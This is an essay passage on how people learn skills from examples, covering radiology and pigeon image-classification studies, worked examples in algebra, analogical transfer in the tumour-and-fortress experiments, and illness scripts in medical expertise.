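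Chen and colleagues gave their learners much less explanation, and no rules. About 140 people, mostly undergraduates with no medical training, looked at X-rays of hips and decided whether each had a fracture. After a mistake, they saw the image again, with arrows pointing to any fracture. Groups trained on different numbers of images, up to 640 shown twice over two days.

Untrained students got 56% right, slightly better than guessing. Groups that saw more images generally did better, but even after 1,280 trials the average student had not caught up with the radiology residents, let alone the qualified radiologists. The best five students in a group did catch up, and Chen and colleagues estimate that such students would need 1,121 images, or about 52 minutes, to match the radiologists.

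Comparing the best students with average radiologists favours the students, although Chen and colleagues argue that radiologists are also selected for ability. They chose the top five students using the first half of the final test and scored them on the second half, so that lucky answers in the first half would not inflate their scores. The task was also much narrower than a radiologist's work, because every image was cropped to the hip and the only question was whether the hip was fractured.

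Chen and colleagues found that students who saw 320 images twice did as well as students who saw 640 different ones. They also found that students who trained only on difficult images did worse than students who trained on a random selection, even though they had more trials (248 against 200). They had predicted the opposite, and suggest that the difficult images gave students a distorted impression of what hips usually look like. That seems plausible, but this group also saw only 62 different images, four times each, so a lack of variety may have contributed.

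### Learning curves in radiology

Professional bodies often require radiologists to read a certain number of cases before certification, but they have mostly set the number by expert agreement. Stegarescu, Burian and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Prostate MRI learning curves*. Ten radiology trainees and four urology trainees, none of whom had read prostate scans before, worked through 200 cases. For each case, they decided whether the scan contained a suspicious area, marked where it was, and then learned whether they had agreed with the experts.

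Most of the improvement came early. Over the first 50 cases, agreement with the experts rose by 24 percentage points among the radiology trainees and 30 among the urology trainees. It levelled off after about 75 cases for the first group and 69 for the second. Final agreement was 77% and 81%, a gap well within the margin of error, and the radiology trainees' years of earlier experience had no detectable effect. With only four urology trainees, though, the study could have missed a fairly large effect.

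The curve may have levelled off as much because of the answers as because of the trainees. The right answer in this study was whatever two experts agreed on, and before discussing the cases they had disagreed about whether the scan was suspicious in 19% of them. Trainees can learn to match the labels only as far as the labels depend on something visible in the scan. If the labels had come from biopsy results instead, the curve might have kept rising or levelled off lower down.

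The number of cases needed also depends on what the reader is learning. *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* followed readers in the British breast screening programme as they learned to read a shortened type of scan. Their ability to spot cancers hardly changed with practice, but they got better at recognising healthy scans. Readers with earlier training in the method reached their peak after 75 scans, while the others were still improving at the end. So 75 cases may be enough for an adult with medical training to learn one narrow judgement. That is far fewer than the million or so chicks a sexer handles in a year, or the number of patterns that psychologists think experts in broader fields have stored.

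### Showing where an expert looks

If learners mainly need to know where to look, an expert could show them without speaking. A teacher can record an expert's gaze with an eye tracker and play it back as a moving circle on the image, usually with the expert's commentary. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* calls these recordings eye-movement modelling examples.

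Litchfield, Ball and colleagues (2010) tried this without commentary in *Viewing another person's eye movements improves identification of pulmonary nodules*. Radiographers searched chest X-rays for nodules, small spots that can be an early sign of lung cancer. In one condition, they first watched 20 seconds of another person's gaze on the same X-ray. That person was either the best of five radiologists or the worst of five first-year students, but the radiographers did not know which.

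Both recordings helped novices and experienced radiographers alike. In a second experiment, only the novices improved consistently, and only with the expert's gaze. In a third, novices also improved after watching an untrained person search for nodules, but not after watching one look at the X-ray for some other purpose. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from seeing which spots someone thought worth checking, and a beginner can provide some of that.

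Litchfield and colleagues warn that the benefit may be short-lived. The recordings helped people with the X-ray in front of them, which is different from teaching them to read the next one. Directing attention also has limits, because people can look at the right place and still misjudge it. Earlier research that Litchfield and colleagues cite found that radiologists had looked directly at about 70% of the nodules they missed.

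Scherff, Kääb and colleagues (2024), in *EYE-ECG*, tested whether a recording teaches a lasting skill. They randomly assigned 91 medical students to study four ECG cases with or without a nine-minute video of a cardiologist's gaze and commentary on 15 other ECGs. On a later test, the video group had gained one or two percentage points more than the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The video was short, and a larger trial might find a small benefit. But the video gave students no extra practice in judging. Both groups worked through only four cases with feedback, whereas the students in Chen's study judged at least 200 images.

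### Pigeons and neural networks

Human learners bring language to the task, so it is hard to be sure that labelled cases alone can teach a skill. Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015), in *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers*, avoided this problem by training pigeons. A bird saw a magnified image of human breast tissue and pecked one coloured button for benign or another for malignant. It got food if it was right and had to try again if it was wrong.

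The pigeons' accuracy rose from 50% to 85% within 15 days, after about 90 looks at each of 24 images. Levenson and colleagues then mixed in new images and gave food for either answer on these, so that the birds could not learn from them. On the first day of testing, the pigeons got 85% of the new images right, against 87% of the familiar ones. They had evidently learned features that distinguish malignant tissue in general. The combined answers of four birds trained on single-colour images separated benign from malignant almost perfectly.

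Pigeons also learned to detect tiny calcium deposits on mammograms, with 72% accuracy on new images. They failed at a third task, judging whether a visible lump on a mammogram was malignant, which trained radiologists also find hard. After 80 days, two of the four birds were getting about 80% of the training images right, but the group did no better than chance on new images because the birds had memorised the training set. That set had only 20 lumps, so more examples might have helped, or the images might not contain a difference that a pigeon can see. A learner can therefore score well on familiar cases without having acquired the skill being taught.

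Engineers train neural networks on labelled images in much the same way, adjusting numerical weights instead of giving food, and they too have to test on new images to check whether a network has merely memorised the old ones. Such networks now help radiologists screen for breast cancer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

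## Learning procedures from worked examples

A worked example is a problem presented together with its solution steps. The learners in the previous section only had to put an image into a category, so seeing the right answer after each attempt was enough. But a beginner in algebra who is told that x is 5 still doesn't know which steps lead to that answer.

### One problem, set two ways

Adeniji and Baker (2023), in *Effects of Worked Example on Students' Learning Outcomes in Complex Algebraic Problems*, gave a pair of equations to secondary school pupils in Nigeria. As an exercise, it would read:

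Find x and y, if x = 2 + y and x + y = 8.

A beginner who can rearrange equations could take several valid steps here but has no reason to prefer one. Rearranging the second equation gives x = 8 − y. Putting that back into the same equation gives 8 = 8, which is true but useless. The beginner then has to remember that this failed and try something else, while keeping both equations and the goal in mind.

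As a worked example, the same problem comes with a solution:

1. Since x equals 2 + y, write 2 + y in place of x in the second equation: (2 + y) + y = 8.
2. Collect the terms: 2 + 2y = 8.
3. Subtract 2 from both sides and divide by 2: y = 3.
4. Put this value into the first equation: x = 2 + 3 = 5.

The pupils studied a solution and then solved a matching problem themselves (x = 1 + y and x + y = 7).

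The educational psychologist John Sweller explains the difference between the two versions with cognitive load theory. Working memory can handle only four or five new pieces of information at a time, and people may lose them within about 20 seconds unless they rehearse them. Someone who doesn't know a method usually compares the current state of the problem with the goal and looks for a move that reduces the difference. This search can produce the right answer, but it uses much of the working memory the person needs to learn the method.

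Sweller calls the load that comes from the material intrinsic and the load that comes from the way it is taught extraneous. The two add up. The worked example and the exercise have the same intrinsic load, since the pupil has to consider x, y and the two equations together in both, but the exercise adds the extraneous load of searching for a solution. A pupil studying the worked example can use the spare capacity to notice that step 1 helps because it leaves an equation with only one unknown. The pupil may then form a schema, a remembered pattern for recognising and solving a class of problems.

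Sweller and his colleagues had already seen people solve problems without learning much from them. In experiments in 1982, students had to turn one number into another using two moves, multiplying by 3 and subtracting 69. To get from 31 to 3, for example, they went through 93, 24 and 72. Most students solved these problems easily, but by the end very few had noticed that the solution was to alternate the two moves.

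### Worked examples against ordinary practice

In *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra* (1985), Sweller and Cooper reported five experiments. The first compared Year 9, Year 11 and university mathematics students. The more experienced students remembered equations better and were better at distinguishing equations that looked alike but needed different solutions. This suggested that skill in algebra depends on a large stock of schemas.

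The other four experiments tested whether beginners would acquire schemas faster by studying worked examples than by solving conventional problems. Studying the examples took much less time than solving the problems, and the students who studied them went on to solve similar problems faster and with fewer errors. Matuschak reports that in the fifth experiment, which gave both groups the same study time, the students who had studied examples took about half as long on similar problems and made a fifth as many errors.

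These large effects appeared only on problems with the same structure as the examples. Sweller and Cooper concluded that beginners had acquired a limited number of schemas but not the general rules of algebra, and that learning those rules might take considerable practice with a wider range of problems.

Worked examples do not always reduce load, and even a complete and correct one can fail to teach because of its layout. *Learning from Examples*, a review by Atkinson, Derry and colleagues (2000), describes a geometry study by Tarmizi and Sweller (1988) in which one group solved six pairs of problems, while another had the first problem of each pair worked out for them. The examples gave no advantage, and the students who had studied them were slower on the later test. The examples' explanations were printed apart from the diagrams, so the students had to keep matching one with the other.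 When Tarmizi and Sweller wrote the explanations into the diagrams, the examples worked better than ordinary practice. Ward and Sweller later found much the same with physics homework in high schools.

Zhu and Simon (1987) taught mathematics in China through carefully ordered sequences of worked examples and problems, without lectures or other direct instruction. They asked 20 students to think aloud as they learned to factorise algebraic expressions, for example turning x² + 5x + 6 into (x + 2)(x + 3). Students learned to recognise when a procedure applied as well as how to carry it out, and most could use their understanding of factorisation to check their results. One middle-school class covered the whole three-year curriculum in algebra and geometry this way. Chi and Bassok (1988), in *Learning From Examples Via Self-Explanations*, report that the course took two years.

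The saving of a year is impressive, but it came from a whole redesigned course. The students also solved many problems, and someone had carefully ordered the examples, so we can't tell how much the worked solutions contributed on their own.

For that, the best evidence is a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many others. Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*, screened 8,033 abstracts and kept 55 studies, which supplied 181 measurements of the effect. They expressed each one as

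g = (average score with worked examples − average score without them) / standard deviation

with a small correction for sample size. The average was 0.48. The University of Delaware, where Barbieri works, puts this as a gain of 18 percentile points, so a student who would have been in the middle of the comparison group would instead be ahead of about 68% of it. The benefit was of medium size both for learning something new and for practising it.

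Most of the articles covered middle-school algebra or geometry, where solutions break naturally into written steps. The average may not be a good guide to subjects whose solutions don't.

Correct examples alone produced larger gains than incorrect ones or a mixture of the two. A newer meta-analysis, *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025), combined 177 results from 42 papers that compared erroneous examples with correct ones or with problem solving. Erroneous examples apparently helped only slightly more, with an average effect size of 0.136.

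### Explaining the steps to oneself

Students can learn quite different things from the same text. Chi and colleagues (1989), in *Self-explanations*, recorded eight students as they learned mechanics from a university textbook. The students studied the background chapters until they could pass a test on them, then talked aloud while reading three worked examples about forces. They also worked on 12 problems modelled on the examples and seven harder ones from the end of the chapter. Their scores on the problems ranged from 28% to 100%, even though all of them had passed the test.

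Chi and Bassok report that the better solvers, who averaged 82%, had produced 15.9 explanations per example, against 4.3 for the weaker ones. Good students also tended to work out points that the examples left unstated, while weaker students often just put the diagram into words. In one example, a block hangs from a knot where three strings meet, and the solution treats the knot as the body without explaining why it chooses the knot over the block. The reason is that all three strings pull on the knot and it isn't moving, so their forces must add up to zero. *The Content of Self-Explanations*, a follow-up, concludes that by working out such points, students constructed new general knowledge that filled gaps in what they had understood from the text.

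Barbieri and colleagues found that worked examples produced smaller gains in studies where students were also prompted to explain the steps than in studies without such prompts.

Both findings can be true. Chi and colleagues observed what students did unprompted, and the students who explained more may have been better at physics to begin with, even if they had passed the same test on the text. Prompting can get weak students to say something, but they still lack the knowledge that a good explanation requires. Explaining also takes time and attention, which, on Sweller's account, worked examples were supposed to save.

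The meta-analysis by Barbieri and colleagues compared studies that used self-explanation prompts with studies that did not, and these may have differed in other ways, such as the age of the students or the difficulty of the test. Many of the tests may also have measured how well students carried out a procedure more than how well they understood it. The result is a good reason not to add prompts automatically, but it is weaker evidence that self-explanation is useless.

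The content of the example probably matters too. Alemdag and colleagues found that erroneous examples helped more when students had to explain the error, or read an explanation of it, than when they did neither. A wrong step can look right until someone explains the error. Students may need less prompting when they read a clear, correct solution.

### Taking the steps away

A student who has studied many solutions still has to learn to produce one. Fading is a way to teach this by removing steps from worked solutions one at a time. Atkinson and colleagues illustrate how this could work with a probability problem. A box contains three red balls and two white ones, and the student must find the probability of drawing a red ball and then a white one without putting the first back.

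- The chance of red on the first draw is 3/5.
- Four balls are left and two are white, so the chance of white on the second draw is 2/4.
- The chance of both is 3/5 × 2/4 = 3/10.

After studying this solution, the student gets a similar problem with the last step missing, then one with the last two missing, and finally one with no steps at all. The student has only a little more to work out each time.

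In *The worked-example effect*, Schwonke, Renkl and colleagues (2009) compared two versions of a Cognitive Tutor, a computer program that helps students as they solve problems. One version also included faded examples. They chose this comparison because critics had suggested that worked examples look good only because researchers compare them with unsupported problem solving. In the first experiment, students with the examples learned about as much as the others but needed less time. A second experiment found the same time saving, so the examples still have a benefit when compared with supported problem solving.

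Fading steps out of worked examples too early may lose some of their advantage. Adeniji and Baker cite studies in which complete examples taught more than partial ones. That makes sense for beginners who can't yet fill in the missing steps, since they have to search for them again.

Leaving the steps in for too long can also hinder learning. Kalyuga and colleagues (2001) gave trainees in mechanical trades either worked examples to study or problems to solve. Inexperienced trainees did better after studying examples, and rated the work as less mentally demanding. Once the trainees had more experience, those who solved problems did better. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect.

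The usual explanation is that an experienced learner already has a schema for the problem, which combines the two equations, two unknowns and several operations that a beginner sees separately into one familiar thing. The written steps are redundant, and reading them takes attention away from using the schema. Atkinson and colleagues give another reason to switch to practice. They describe a theory in which learners begin by copying examples and then form verbal rules, but need a lot of practice before they can perform smoothly without consulting those rules.

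Adeniji and Baker also report a full reversal among the stronger of their 72 pupils, but their evidence is less convincing. They had no control group, and they used scores on the first test to divide the pupils into stronger and weaker groups. Some pupils in the stronger group will have had a good day, and would tend to score lower the next time whatever happened in between. Likewise, some in the weaker group will have had a bad day and would tend to improve. The average gain had also partly faded three weeks later.

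Because of expertise reversal, no single amount of detail in a worked example suits every reader. Four lines of algebra may be too little for a novice but distract a more experienced reader, so the writer has to know who will read the example. An expert sitting beside the learner can instead adjust the help as they go.

### When the example contradicts the instructions

People usually get instructions and an example together, so it is hard to tell which they are using. LeFevre and Dixon (1986) separated the two by making them conflict. For instance, the written instructions might be to find the next item in a series, while the example below them shows someone picking out the item that doesn't belong. Your answers would show which you followed.

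LeFevre and Dixon gave people problems that required finding a pattern. Most people in their six experiments consistently followed the example and ignored the written procedure, according to *Use of Examples and Procedures in Problem Solving* (Reed and Bolstad, 1991).

When a worked example contains a mistake, learners are likely to follow it even if the correct rule is printed next to it. This doesn't prove that people learn better from examples. Someone who notices the conflict may reasonably decide that they have misread the instructions, because a general description is easier to misunderstand than a finished solution.

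Other evidence suggests that people rely heavily on examples even when nothing conflicts with them. Chi and Bassok describe a study by Pirolli and Anderson in which 18 of 19 beginners used the example when they first tried to write a type of computer program. They also cite indirect evidence from VanLehn that some kind of learning from examples could explain 85% of the systematic errors made by several thousand arithmetic students. On that account, many of the children had learned a wrong procedure from their examples.

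### What the steps add and what they leave out

Reed and Bolstad tried to measure what an example adds to a rule. They used problems in which two people share a job. If Ann can type a manuscript in 10 hours and Florence can type it in 5, how long will they take together? The general equation is

rate₁ × time₁ + rate₂ × time₂ = amount of work

and the solution fills it in as (1/10)h + (1/5)h = 1, so h is 3 hours and 20 minutes. The equation by itself does not tell a student that "10 hours" has to become 1/10, or that both times are the same unknown h.

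Sixty-five algebra students spent five minutes studying a worked example, a set of rules for finding each quantity, or both. They could look back at this material while writing equations for eight new problems. Students with only the rules got 15% of the equations right, compared with 34% for those with only the example and 42% for those with both. The difference between the example-only group and the group with both could be due to chance.

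Reed and Bolstad explain the poor result for rules by how errors accumulate across an equation's five values, all of which must be right. They estimate that a student has a 0.96 chance of correctly copying the form of a value from the example, but only a 0.65 chance of correctly applying a rule. On a problem that exactly matches the example, students who have the example would therefore get the whole equation right about 82% of the time (0.96⁵), compared with about 12% (0.65⁵) for students who have only the rules.

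The model fits the overall scores well, but its estimates for individual values are much too high. When Reed and Bolstad marked the values separately, students with only the example got 77% of the copyable ones right, and students with only the rules got 46% of all values right. The estimates were too high because students who got an equation wrong tended to get several parts of it wrong. The general point that a rule gives a student more chances to make a mistake still holds.

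In a second experiment, one group studied two examples, one simple and one complex. On the six problems that changed one or two quantities from the simple example, this group averaged 66%. Students given a simple example and rules averaged 44%, and those given only rules averaged 8%. Reed and Bolstad chose the two examples to span the test problems, so students who studied both could often copy a value that the others had to work out from a rule.

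A worked example shows how to turn the words of a problem into the symbols of a rule and what order to do the steps in, but it usually doesn't show when each step is the right one to take. Chi and Bassok illustrate this with a program by Neves that learned algebra by comparing successive lines of a solution. From 3x + 4 = 0 followed by 3x = −4, it inferred that a number on the left should be subtracted from both sides. The rule works for that equation, but applying it to 7 = 3x + 1 gives 0 = 3x − 6, which is correct yet no closer to a solution for x.

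Human students seem to put most of their effort into learning when to take an action, which a written solution doesn't show. Zhu, Lee and Simon analysed recordings of students learning mathematics and physics from examples and problems, and described what they learned as pairs of a condition and an action. The students gave most of their attention to the conditions, first working out when an action was appropriate and then refining those conditions.

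A learner has to notice that a condition is missing before they can work it out. In Chi and Bassok's study, the good students judged more accurately whether they had understood a step, and usually began explaining when they realised they had not. A student who is not puzzled by "consider the knot to be the body" will go on to the next line, and would not ask about it even if the author were in the room.

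## Why a single example seldom transfers to a new problem

Reed and Bolstad's algebra students had the worked example in front of them and knew it was there to help. Outside a lesson, people usually have to remember a useful example themselves. Psychologists call applying an old solution to a new problem "transfer." Their experiments show that people often know an example that would solve their problem, and could apply it, but don't think of it.

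### The tumour and the fortress

Many of these experiments use a puzzle from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour, and the doctor cannot operate. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through. Weaker rays would harm neither. How can the doctor use the rays to destroy the tumour and spare the healthy tissue?

The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at the same time. Each is harmless to the tissue it crosses, but together they are strong enough to destroy the tumour where they meet. Only two of Duncker's 42 participants found this answer, and both needed prompting. More people found it when the puzzle said "particles" instead of "rays", which suggests that people struggle partly because they do not think of rays as something they can divide.

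In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) wrote a story with the same solution in a different setting. A general wants to capture a fortress in the centre of a country. Many roads lead to it, but they contain mines that only a large force would set off. The general divides the army into small groups and sends each down a different road so that they all reach the fortress at once.

| Fortress story | Radiation problem |
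|---|---|
| A general has an army | A doctor has rays |
| The fortress is in the centre of the country | The tumour is inside the body |
| The whole army on one road would set off the mines | Strong rays along one path would destroy healthy tissue |
| One small group could not capture the fortress | One weak ray would not affect the tumour |
| The general divides the army and places small groups on different roads | The doctor uses several weak rays, placed around the body |
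| The groups reach the fortress together and capture it | The rays reach the tumour together and destroy it |

The story matches the problem imperfectly. The army corresponds to the rays, but the mines would destroy the army, whereas the rays do the destroying. The story also includes many roads, while the problem doesn't mention many paths through the body, so the reader has to supply them.

People manage this well if someone tells them to use the story. In the first experiment, all ten students who read it proposed converging rays, and none of the ten who read no story did. Other students read versions in which the general found a road without mines or dug a tunnel. Of those who read about the open road, 70% suggested sending the rays down an open passage such as the oesophagus, against 20% of everyone else. Of those who read about the tunnel, 80% suggested cutting or inserting a tube through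 to the tumour, against 43% of everyone else. The problem rules out an operation, so an example can evidently pass on a bad solution too.

### Knowing the story without thinking of it

Gick and Holyoak then had 27 students memorise three stories, including the one about the fortress, in what looked like a test of recall. After a short break, the students tried the radiation problem. Gick and Holyoak told 12 of them that one of the stories might give them a hint, and 11 of those 12 (92%) found the converging-rays solution. Only three of the other 15 (20%) found it, and two of those three said they had not considered using the stories.

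Both groups remembered the fortress story equally well, recalling about 32 and 34 of its 43 statements. The students without the hint did not connect the story with the problem, though most could presumably have applied it. The hint did not specify which story to use or how it applied.

Psychologists distinguish spontaneous transfer, which happens without anyone pointing out the connection, from hinted transfer, which happens after someone has. The groups in this experiment were small, but Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, give similar figures as typical of this work: about 10% of people solve the radiation problem with no story, 30% after reading the story, and 75% after reading it and getting a hint. Since 10% would have solved it anyway, the story alone helps only about one person in five. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving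 and prospective memory*, repeated the experiment and also found that the hint made a significant difference.

Even one in five may overstate the rate of spontaneous transfer, because people who get a story and a puzzle in the same session may guess that the experimenter paired them for a reason. When Spencer and Weisberg separated the two with a delay or a change of setting, they found no spontaneous transfer.

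### Surface and structure

The psychologist Dedre Gentner's theory of structure mapping helps to explain what people miss. Two situations can have similar objects, such as a bird in each, or share simple relations between objects, such as one attacking another. They can also share higher-order relations, such as causes, which connect the simpler ones. An analogy matches each object in one situation with one in the other so that the relations still hold, however different the objects are. Suppose events A, B and C in one story resemble events x, y and z, respectively, in another. If A causes B and B causes C, the stories are analogous when x causes y and y causes z, but not when x causes y and z causes x.

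Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, varied the objects and the causal structure of stories separately. Thirty-six students read 32 short stories, 12 of them fillers. In one of the stories, a hunter whose arrows have no feathers shoots at Karla, a hawk, and misses. Karla gives him some of her feathers, and in gratitude he promises never to shoot at hawks again. A week later, the students read 20 new stories and wrote down any of the original stories that came to mind. Each new story shared the basic events of an original, but its characters could be similar or different, and its causal plot could be the same or different. Other people rated how well they could infer one story in each pair from the other, on a scale from 1 to 5.

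| New story, for Karla's set | Characters | Causal plot | Old story recalled | Rating of the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An eagle gives feathers to an attacker, who promises peace | similar | same | 56% | 4.41 |
| An eagle gives feathers in return for peace, then dies from an arrow that carries them | similar | different | 53% | 2.70 |
| A country sells computers to an attacker, who promises peace | different | same | 12% | 4.16 |
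| A country sells computers in return for peace, then suffers an attack by missiles they guide | different | different | 9% | 2.58 |

Similar characters raised recall by 44 percentage points, while the same plot raised it by three. But people rated matches mainly by plot, so they were recalling matches that they themselves considered poor.

The students' difficulty seems to lie in retrieving the plots rather than in taking them in. In another experiment, people who had to choose between possible matches could tell them apart by their structure.

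Holyoak and Koh suggest that each feature of a new problem might activate memories that share it, and that a memory comes to mind once its total activation is high enough. A story about a general shares few features with a problem about a doctor, so medical memories are likely to come up first. Searching only by the features that matter would avoid this, but beginners don't yet know which features of an unfamiliar problem matter, and the example they failed to retrieve might have shown them.

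Holyoak and Koh also tested surface and structure with a story closer to the radiation problem. The filament of an expensive light bulb has broken, and a laser strong enough to repair it would shatter the glass, so the owners aim several weak lasers at it from different directions. Some versions replaced the lasers with ultrasound, which is less like X-rays. Others changed the reason for the solution by making the glass safe and each machine too weak to repair the filament alone.

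Before a hint, 69% of people who read the original version solved the radiation problem. The share was 38% when only the instrument changed, from lasers to ultrasound, 33% when only the reason changed, and 13% when both did. After a hint, the instrument made little difference (68% for lasers and 64% for ultrasound), but the reason still mattered (78% with fragile glass and 54% without).

Structure therefore affected spontaneous transfer here about as much as surface did, but it had almost no effect on recall in the hawk experiment. The tasks probably explain some of the difference. Gentner and her colleagues asked people to report anything that came to mind, while people solving a problem may discard a memory that looks useless before mentioning it.

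The 69% also shows that one example can transfer quite well if the new problem looks enough like it. In another of Holyoak and Koh's experiments, 21 psychology students had learned the radiation problem from their textbook and in class. Three to seven days later, 81% of them solved the light bulb problem without a hint, compared with one of the ten students whose textbooks did not cover the radiation problem.

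### Comparing two examples

In 1983 Gick and Holyoak tried to improve spontaneous transfer from a single story by having people summarise it, or by adding a statement of the principle or a diagram. None of these helped much. Adding a second story, in which a fire chief puts out a blaze by having a circle of firefighters throw many buckets of water at once, worked better. People who read both stories and described how they were similar solved the radiation problem more often than people who read only one relevant story. The soldiers in one story and the water in the other have little in common except how they are used, so comparing the stories may leave people with a schema for using many small forces from different directions.

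Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, tested whether people had to compare the two stories or could just read them. Without a hint, 47% of those who compared the stories solved the problem, against 16% of those who only read and summarised them. After a hint, the totals rose to 68% and 74%, so the comparison mainly helped people notice that the stories were relevant.

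Comparing the stories helped little when people then spent half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire before seeing the problem. Only 11% of them solved it without a hint, about what Catrambone and Holyoak would expect from people who had read no story. Many had written down similarities between the stories that didn't help with the problem, such as a hero who saved the day.

Catrambone and Holyoak eventually got 74% of 23 students to solve the radiation problem without a hint, a week after the students had worked with three examples, answered detailed questions about the goals, obstacles and methods, and studied model answers. The problem had also been reworded to specify that the rays had to reach the tumour "all at once", which echoed the simultaneous attacks in the stories. In an earlier experiment with similar questions, 53% solved the problem with this wording and 18% without it, which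 suggests that the wording mattered a good deal. Even when teachers choose the examples and questions, they usually can't control how a later problem will be worded.

Negotiation training is a more practical test. One strategy that students learn from cases is the contingent contract, whose terms depend on a future event. For example, two companies that disagree about future sales can agree on a price that rises if sales do. *Analogical Encoding Facilitates Knowledge Transfer in Negotiation* (Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner, 1999) found that business students who compared two cases were nearly three times as likely to use the strategy from those cases in their own negotiations as students who studied the same cases separately. In *Analogical Learning in Negotiation Teams* (Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner, 2003), teams that analysed the two cases separately did no better than teams with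 no training. *Learning and Transfer* (Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson) found that giving people more help with the comparison increased transfer.

Comparing cases also helps with other materials. *Learning Through Case Comparisons* (Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn, 2013) combined 336 tests from 57 experiments and found an average advantage of half a standard deviation, about the same as the worked examples effect in mathematics. Some of the control groups had studied the same cases one after another, but others had received no teaching, so the average does not isolate what comparing cases adds to reading them. Results varied widely. In three experiments by Schwartz and Bransford, students compared cases before learning the principle behind them, and the effects were between about 1.5 and 1.8 standard deviations. A few other studies found slightly negative effects.

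Alfieri and colleagues found larger benefits when learners looked for similarities, when they received the principle after comparing, when the material was perceptual, and when the test came immediately. These are differences between studies that also varied in other ways, but the advantage of immediate testing is consistent with Catrambone and Holyoak's results after a half-hour delay.

### Scientists and politicians use analogies all the time

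The psychologist Kevin Dunbar objected that these experiments make people look worse at analogy than they are. In the 1990s he recorded meetings at molecular biology laboratories and found that scientists used analogies frequently. He and Isabelle Blanchette also studied newspaper coverage of the 1995 referendum on Quebec independence and found that politicians and journalists drew many of their analogies from subjects far from politics, such as family life and medicine.

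The biologists' analogies are fairly easy to reconcile with the psychology experiments, because the biologists mostly compared their work with similar experiments or related organisms. The political analogies are harder to explain by surface similarity. Dunbar argued that people who make up their own analogies think about structure, while people who read a story for a memory test have little reason to.

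Expertise may also help. Holyoak and Koh point out that experts in physics represent problems by their underlying structure, so they should be better at retrieving remote examples. But in a study by Novick that Gentner and colleagues describe, expert mathematicians often began by retrieving a problem that only looked similar, just as novices did, though they were quicker to reject it.

Field studies and laboratory experiments also measure different things. Dunbar could record the analogies people used, but not the useful ones they failed to think of. A politician can choose any comparison that makes the point, whereas a participant in the radiation experiment must think of one particular story to succeed. People may therefore use analogies often and still miss the one example that would have solved their problem.

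### Sending an example to a stranger

If the sender knows which question the recipient has to answer, the retrieval problem is easy to fix. The sender can put the example next to the question and say that it may help, which is all that Gick and Holyoak's hint did. Even after the hint, about a quarter of the people in one of their experiments never found the converging-rays solution. Explaining which parts of the example correspond to which parts of the problem might help some of them.

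The sender's job is harder when they do not know the recipient's question. Someone with a medical problem will probably look for medical examples and miss a story filed under "military". A better label would say when the solution applies, such as when a single strong force would damage whatever surrounds its target. The recipient would still have to recognise their own problem in that description, and Gick and Holyoak's attempt to add a principle to one story suggests that the label may not be enough.

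The sender can also add a second example from a different setting and ask the recipient what the two have in common. This takes more space and reading time. The question must also ask about the goal, the obstacle and the method, or the recipient may notice only that both stories have a hero. A bounded worker would at least avoid the delay that weakened the effect in Catrambone and Holyoak's experiments, because it could read both examples and the new problem in the same workspace.

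## Teaching by cases in medicine and law

Participants in the radiation experiments had at most three stories to learn from. Medical and law students work through far more cases, and they have to recognise the next one without a hint. In medicine, a case is a patient's background, complaints and test results. In law, it is usually a judge's written decision in a dispute.

### What an illness script contains

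An illness script is a clinician's mental picture of how a disease typically arises, presents and develops. *The Role of Illness Scripts in the Development of Medical Diagnostic Expertise* (Custers, Boshuizen and Schmidt, 1998) divides scripts into three parts, as Feltovich and Barrows proposed in 1984. Enabling conditions are facts about the patient that make the disease more likely, such as age, occupation or medical history. The fault is what has gone wrong in the body. The consequences are the complaints, signs and symptoms that follow.

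Suppose a 28-year-old man comes to hospital after two days of fever and shivering, and the doctor notices needle marks on his arm. The doctor might think of acute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart.

| Part of the script | Acute bacterial endocarditis | This patient |
|---|---|---|
| Enabling conditions | Injecting drugs, or a damaged or artificial heart valve | Needle marks on the arm |
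| Fault | Bacteria enter the blood, settle on a heart valve and damage it | Hidden, so the doctor orders blood cultures and an ultrasound scan of the heart |
| Consequences | Fever, shivering, a new heart murmur, small dark spots where clots have lodged in the skin | Fever and shivering; the doctor listens for a murmur and checks the fingers and toes |

Fever and shivering fit dozens of diseases, but together with the needle marks they bring this script to mind. The doctor then knows what else to look for. If the heart sounds normal and the tests are negative, the doctor tries another script. Custers and colleagues compare this to eating out, where people expect a menu when they sit down because they have a script for restaurants.

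Custers and colleagues cite research by Elstein, who found that in about 90% of consultations, doctors thought of a first diagnosis as soon as the patient had stated the main complaint. Experts' early guesses tend to be better, but even experts do not all have the same script for a disease. *Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning* attributes these differences to the different patients they have seen, and suggests that the differences in scripts explain why experts often approach similar problems differently.

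### From textbook knowledge to remembered patients

*A Cognitive Perspective on Medical Expertise* (Schmidt, Norman and Boshuizen, 1990) proposes that expert doctors rely more on illness scripts and memories of actual patients than on superior reasoning or a deep knowledge of disease mechanisms. *On Acquiring Expertise in Medicine* (Schmidt and Boshuizen, 1993) describes how doctors develop this expertise.

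Medical students begin by learning long chains of cause and effect. When fourth-year students explained a case of endocarditis, they tried to account for almost every detail, often starting from basic physiology. Specialists in internal medicine left out the bacteria, the inflammation and the infected valve, and used a few condensed terms such as sepsis and embolism. Schmidt and Boshuizen call this encapsulation. A doctor who uses the same chain repeatedly comes to treat it as a single concept, but can still spell out the steps if necessary.

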